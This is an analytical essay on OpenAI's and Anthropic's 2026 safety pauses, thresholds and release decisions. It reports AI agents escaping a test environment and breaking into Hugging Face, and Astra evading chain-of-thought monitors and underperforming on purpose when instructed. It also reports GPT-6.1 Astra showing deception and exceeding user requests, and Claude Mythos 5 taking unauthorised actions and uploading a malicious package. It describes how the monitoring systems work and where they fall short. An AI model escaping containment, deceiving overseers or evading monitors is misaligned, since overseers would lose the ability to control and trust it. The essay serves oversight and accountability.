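The second warning was the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

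OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company concluded from retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI also was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

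The incident bears on the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI read its rule on misalignment safeguards narrowly and decided that the safeguards could wait. The rule was meant to guard against a model breaking out of its containment, the danger that arose five months later, in July. OpenAI may not have broken the rule then, because a hacking test is not obviously the "large-scale internal deployment" that the rule covers.

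Astra had no part in the incident. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
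- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it described its pauses and new monitoring in more detail and said it would rewrite the framework. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in one browser component. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. Working with experts, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

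OpenAI could still have argued for a lower rating, since a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. It chose the Critical rating before any outside body had published evidence that would have forced it to. In December, the UK AI Security Institute said its own tests supported that rating for Astra and for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

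### What OpenAI paused

Several of OpenAI's pauses overlapped, and none stopped all of the company's work. Most applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.

| When | What OpenAI paused | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research systems that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet | OpenAI restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the rest case by case |
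| Two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training for Astra | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Each piece of work could resume once it complied, but many had not by 18 August |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements |
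| From 20 September | One training run at first, and later all other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had said it would first confirm a fix and test the system further |

The longest of the August pauses delayed Astra's successors, not Astra itself, which OpenAI released in September. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but it never published the original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. It released Astra 27 days after the August announcement.

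The delay was short, but Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that it might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

### Checking the release against the Critical rules

OpenAI's framework has fewer instructions for Critical models than for High ones, but several of them are clear enough to check.

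| What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What OpenAI says it did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| "halt further development" until it has specified Critical safeguards and security controls | Stopped Astra work that fell short of new controls and continued the rest | Partly, or fully on a generous reading |
| Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development" | Isolated and encrypted the model, monitored its use of tools, and tested its alignment before wider staff use | Probably, once the August controls were in place |
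| Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release | Concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did so | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Guard against both malicious people and a misaligned model | Built separate protections for each | Yes |
| Make the case for its safeguards "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity" if a model can undermine them | Reported that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring, and released it with several layers of protection | Doubtful |
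| "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level" | Announced a rewrite, then released Astra under the 2025 text | No |

The halt rule is the hardest to apply. In February, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. If it had treated Astra as Critical on the same grounds from 7 August, the rule would have required it to stop all further development until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new requirements.

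OpenAI could reasonably argue that the stricter controls it listed in the same announcement on 7 August were the specification the rule demanded. The framework does not require safeguards to be quantified or to appear in a formal standard. On that reading, the halt ended almost as soon as it began, and OpenAI could continue any work that complied.

But in August OpenAI wrote only that it was "implementing" the controls on its list. Eleven days later, it had defined stronger requirements for its research systems but had only started to put them in place. It published its fullest account of what a Critical model needs on 1 September, after it had restarted the large training run. OpenAI therefore followed the rule's purpose, which was to keep a dangerous model from getting ahead of its protections, more clearly than it followed the rule's wording, which a complete three-week stop would have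 clearly satisfied.

The missed update to the framework was a smaller failing, because "we expect to" is a forecast, not a promise. But if OpenAI had published a Critical standard in 2025, before it had a product to sell, readers could have compared Astra's safeguards with that standard. Instead, OpenAI chose the safeguards, decided what would count as enough, and announced both decisions in the same post.

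In its three posts before the release, OpenAI also does not say who made these decisions. It writes only "we" and does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

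OpenAI released Astra without rewording or loosening the rule, and without invoking its competitor clause. By contrast, Anthropic had earlier narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reinterpreted its misalignment rule on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The safeguards and their cost

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack somebody, or Astra might do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

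OpenAI tried to prevent criminal use of Astra by training it to refuse dangerous requests, adding classifiers to detect misuse, and setting stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. The restriction on advanced hacking features also makes a jailbreak less useful to anyone who doesn't have access to them.

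To guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI relied on alignment training and monitoring. It tested Astra in a simulated hacking exercise modelled on the July incident, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If OpenAI had run 300 such tests without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Training may also have prepared Astra for this kind of test. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to explain how the test related to training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

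In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

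Under this arrangement, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is a long time for an agent that can find and exploit new flaws by itself, but much better than the week OpenAI took to discover the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a group of agents needs 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring them takes about 200 more. That is about a sixth of the combined total, not a fifth of the machine as Constantin describes it, and the figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that the computing power needed for monitoring varies a good deal between tasks.

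This is still a substantial expense for a company that is always short of chips. OpenAI also extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the low estimate is four times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

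OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops. People who find and fix security flaws, who were among those OpenAI most wanted to help, would face the most disruption at launch.

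### The risks that OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's most serious admission is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Like other reasoning models, Astra works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI's monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

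OpenAI also instructed Astra to try to escape detection. The model could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggested to the company that the model might evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need less reasoning.

These results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. Without such instructions, Astra behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. A model that is better at evading monitors might also be flagged less often, but OpenAI's other alignment tests also found an improvement, which makes it less likely that evasion explains all of it.

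OpenAI's compliance is most doubtful on the framework's requirement that, if a model rated High or Critical can undermine its safeguards, the company's case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI mostly answered with evidence that Astra is disinclined to misbehave, which doesn't address what the model could do if it tried. The company does have defences that don't depend on the model's written reasoning being honest, such as detectors that inspect its internal activity and the isolation of OpenAI's research systems. But readers can't easily tell how well these would work if the chain of thought became useless.

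The ability to do badly on purpose could also make a dangerous model look weak. Under OpenAI's framework, staff must find a way around this or assume the worst plausible result. The problem hardly matters for Astra's hacking ability, which already has the highest rating. It matters more for biology and AI research, where a model that hid its skills could receive a lower rating than it should. It also makes the lack of a risk tier for loss of control more serious.

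### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant it to work only with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to proceed. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI knew which part of its argument no longer held, and it extended the pause to other models that might depend on the same protection. OpenAI responded better than it had in July, when it did not notice the problem for a week,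 but this was the second time in about two months that a model had got past a barrier the company was relying on.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

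This is stronger evidence of restraint than the delay to Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned product rather than postponing one by a few weeks. The sacrifice was smaller, though, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, the September pause might have disrupted an October launch anyway, and a deceptive model that ignores its instructions might have sold badly. OpenAI also went on adding products, and on 29 September it updated Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

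The framework probably did not strictly require the decision. OpenAI's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because of its behaviour. Behaviour does count under the framework when OpenAI argues that a powerful model is safe. OpenAI can support that argument with "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, but also with good monitoring or tight limits on what the model can access, so it could have tried to justify a release on those other grounds. However, it had introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and it had said in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour.

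Outsiders don't know where the bar was or how far the model fell below it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford similarly called for independent oversight and a way for people to find out how companies reach these decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

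OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by the second half of November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Google's new Gemini 4 Neon. Scrapping GPT-6.1 therefore left a gap of weeks in OpenAI's releases. Whether it made the next model safer depends on what OpenAI changed. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove it, so the best evidence of a fix would be good behaviour in situations unlike those tests.

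### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as its two reasons for slowing down in August. The incident better explains the first pauses in training, because OpenAI stopped some of its research immediately afterwards, before it knew that Astra might be Critical. Earlier in the week of the August announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

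The framework better explains what happened to Astra in particular. As soon as OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical, it extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluation, to every use of Astra with tools. It also publicly named a danger in a product it was about to sell. Without a written threshold, OpenAI would have had less reason to announce anything on 7 August, and journalists would have had no obvious question to ask about the model's rating.

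But OpenAI's written rule on internal safeguards was the same in February, when the company went ahead with GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards. Astra's higher rating partly explains why OpenAI treated it differently, since the company requires more at Critical than at High. The July incident probably explains much of the rest, because two other models had just escaped from a test environment and it was hard to argue that another wouldn't.

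It is harder to tell whether government attention influenced the delay. The Trump administration was developing a process for testing models before release, and officials had briefed some companies on it that week. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". If that is accurate, OpenAI decided to delay before it told the government, though it may still have been trying to avoid tougher government action. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the limited release with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model whose abilities had drawn regulators' scrutiny, and reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra came out. California's subpoena came in September, too late to explain the August delay.

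OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. If criminals had used Astra for a major attack soon after the July incident, business customers might have left and courts might have been less forgiving. A company that wanted to reduce that risk while losing as little revenue as possible would choose a brief delay followed by limited access. On the other hand, OpenAI waited even though its rivalry with Anthropic gave it a reason to launch in early August. It was trying to regain the initiative, and it presented Astra as better than Anthropic's best models.

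Most likely, the incident made OpenAI willing to slow down, and the framework determined which model it slowed and how it described the danger. Commercial interests then helped keep the delay short. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation less well, because no capability threshold forced the decision and no break-in by that model had become public. In that case, OpenAI seems to have acted mainly on its own test results.

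### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but gave no deadline. It said the new approach would cover training as well as release, and would reflect more capable models and the settings in which they work. It also intended to involve outside organisations. By early December it did not appear to have published a new version, so the April 2025 text still governed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

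OpenAI had published several pieces of what might become the new rules. On 28 September, the day it confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it issued its first guidelines for safety cases. They cover technical safeguards, how staff run a training project, and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

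A safety case for training would fill a gap in the 2025 framework, which concentrates on the decision to release a model. The models in the July and September incidents escaped before OpenAI had released them to the public. The safety case would have to explain in advance what the model can reach, what would catch it if it went further, and how staff would stop it.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is a great improvement on the August procedure, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a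 problem. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, can talk to employees, and follow rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They could answer some of the questions that Astra's system card leaves open, including how well the other safeguards work when the chain of thought can't be trusted.

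These are useful changes, and some are stricter than anything in the 2025 framework. But OpenAI has announced them in blog posts, and it can change a practice described in a post more quietly than one written into a numbered framework with a change log. The next version of the framework will need to state what safeguards a Critical model requires, whether "halt further development" means all development, and how well a model must score on the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

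## Anthropic's release decisions and its research threshold, April to November 2026

Anthropic began holding models back four months before OpenAI delayed Astra. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix software flaws. It had dropped its pause commitment in February, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now required a delay only in rare circumstances. Even so, Anthropic restricted or paused its work several times over the next seven months, mostly for reasons its policy does not cover.

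### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. It was the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview to selected customers. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by the model itself, and one for AI research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's promises at the other thresholds do not include such a restriction. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, it would have had to keep its ASL-3 protections and publish an analysis of how the model changed the risk.

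In the same version, Anthropic made explicit that it could take measures such as a pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". The Mythos restriction was a choice of this kind. It may have been just as cautious as anything OpenAI did with Astra, but OpenAI had a published threshold for hacking, so outsiders could ask whether Astra had crossed it and what OpenAI then had to do. Anthropic had no such threshold and could have opened access to Mythos Preview a week later without explaining why.

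Anthropic later made restricted access routine. In November it released one underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

### The government orders a withdrawal

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system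 in practice.

The government made this decision, so Anthropic could not avoid it by amending or reinterpreting its own rules. The episode is also a rough test of how much a delay harms a developer. Anthropic lost its best products for 19 days, and five months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Customers may forgive a government order more readily than a voluntary delay, but the episode still makes it hard to argue that a few weeks out of the market would ruin a leading developer.

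### Training stops after Claude's own incidents

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

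Anthropic attributed the behavior to "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 initially believed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. It was also willing to do harm to finish its task. Anthropic traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn rewards in ways its trainers did not intend.

Anthropic then built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything resembling an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a human. As described, this is faster than OpenAI's arrangement, which gives staff time to resolve an alert before a pause. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

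The RSP did not require this pause either. Anthropic promises to report on the abilities, behaviour and monitoring of models that could carry out sabotage, but not to stop training them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The objection is fair, because nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted from its policy that these incidents would stop training, or what would allow training to resume.

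### Eleven months without a filter

The policy did require a Risk Report, and Anthropic published its second on 14 August. The most damaging disclosure concerned the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, which had been the main new defence for Claude Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on chats involving contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the classifiers, until April 2026.

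Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low". Since October 2024 its policy had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, so some contractors might have qualified for an exemption. But Anthropic can't have decided to exempt them from a filter it thought was running. The gap was probably a lapse in the ASL-3 protections, and it counts against Anthropic's otherwise good record on Opus 4, although contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public.

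Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", that it has no plans to sell. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of these reports but was won over because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Outsiders would probably not have learned about the contractor chats otherwise.

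### Four definitions of one threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. It has rewritten the threshold's definition three times since May 2025.

| Version | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| **2.2, May 2025** | Lower level: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Higher level: effective computing power grows as much in one year as it did in two at the 2018–2024 average. |
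| **3.0, February 2026** | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. |
| **3.1, April 2026** | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. |
| **3.4, July 2026** | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI helped much, and further acceleration must be likely, not just possible. |

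Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that this measure grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computing, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training run. Two years of this growth in a single year would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the lower level. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If a model had reached the level, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Dropping the level changed little in practice, because Anthropic was already writing such reports for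 its strongest models and kept a separate threshold for sabotage. But outsiders lost an early marker just as a model was getting close to it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

An example shows what changed in July. Suppose good ideas are running out, and AI progress would fall to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI. This could count as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before.

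Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and that a steady pace of progress may continue. This reason is coherent, but AI would be doing much of the research in this example, and people might find it harder to understand and control, whether or not progress was accelerating. The timing is also awkward. Version 3.4, which made the threshold harder to cross, took effect on 8 July, and the August report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood one week later, on 15 July.

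### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

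METR, which had access to the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) on 5 November. Using the report's own figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

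Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2 times. In Anthropic's illustration, effective computing power normally grows 9-fold a year, so it would grow about 76-fold at 1.97 times the normal rate of progress and 81-fold at twice the rate. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a best guess, but it made the threshold seem further away than it was.

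Anthropic also treated doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold differently than it had in 2025. Under version 2.2, such doubt led to stronger safeguards, as it did for Opus 4. Under version 3.4, a model counts as crossing the research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. Under the earlier approach, METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would probably have required action.

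METR also measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment beyond free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

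Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. Cotra also explains why doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

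Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing takes 3 × 3 = 9 times the labour. Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times the labour at first, and perhaps 10 times by now, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. These rough estimates suggest that by the time a company meets the threshold, AI has already transformed how the company does research.

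Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, but a company protecting a commercial lead would make the same redactions.

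The terms of outside review improved during the year. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of the misalignment section but removed nothing from it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In November, Anthropic could redact METR's work, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

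### The November filing

Anthropic announced in its prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner traced the wording through successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

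In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. The card is compatible with the filing, which is about where Anthropic's research is heading rather than about one model. Under the policy, a doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it.

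Relying on expectations was the more cautious choice, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

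Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus understates a material risk, which may explain why the plainest statement about a safety threshold appeared there first.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to stop when it meets this threshold. The table compares the main provisions of version 3.4 with the situation after 10 November.

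| Provision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Discuss in the next Risk Report whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and meets the standard it recommends for the industry | Yes. The report is due by mid-February 2027. |
| Carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and assess models' alignment systematically | Yes, but largely as public goals that Anthropic can revise. |
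| Get a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model | Only when Anthropic concludes that a particular model crosses the threshold. |
| Delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Probably not, because its rivals are close. |
| Delay until its protections match those of its competitors, if all of them are careful | Probably not, because Anthropic would need strong evidence about every close rival. |
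| Meet the standard it recommends for the industry | No. |

The rule on outside review applies to particular models, but Anthropic based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its future models and overall pace. It had not placed Mythos 5.2 above the threshold. If the next Risk Report covers only models like Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could redact the report heavily without triggering a compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still demand one under a power Anthropic gave it in April.

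Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", so the November determination could have triggered the promise. But Amodei wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which nearly rules out a clear lead.

The protections would be much stronger if they met the industry standard. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

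### The steps of 30 November

Amodei announced several voluntary measures on 30 November, in the second of the *We Must Pace the Frontier* essays:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
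- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and weight security before training the next generation of models. This works like an if-then commitment, except that Anthropic did not publish the standard in advance, so outsiders will have trouble telling in January whether it has met the standard or just no longer wants to wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay, in which Amodei does not mention the research threshold. The determination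 20 days earlier may still have influenced the decision, since both concern models that Anthropic has yet to build.

Anthropic paused general releases three weeks after launching its newest models, when it had the least to lose by waiting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. The pause will be much stronger evidence of restraint if it continues after a rival releases a better model.

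The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests the law should require before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, so if the new model would make their research 10% faster, they lose about 1.4 days of work. The wait may still be worthwhile if it gives them time to find a serious flaw before the model starts writing code for its successor.

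### How much six weeks buys

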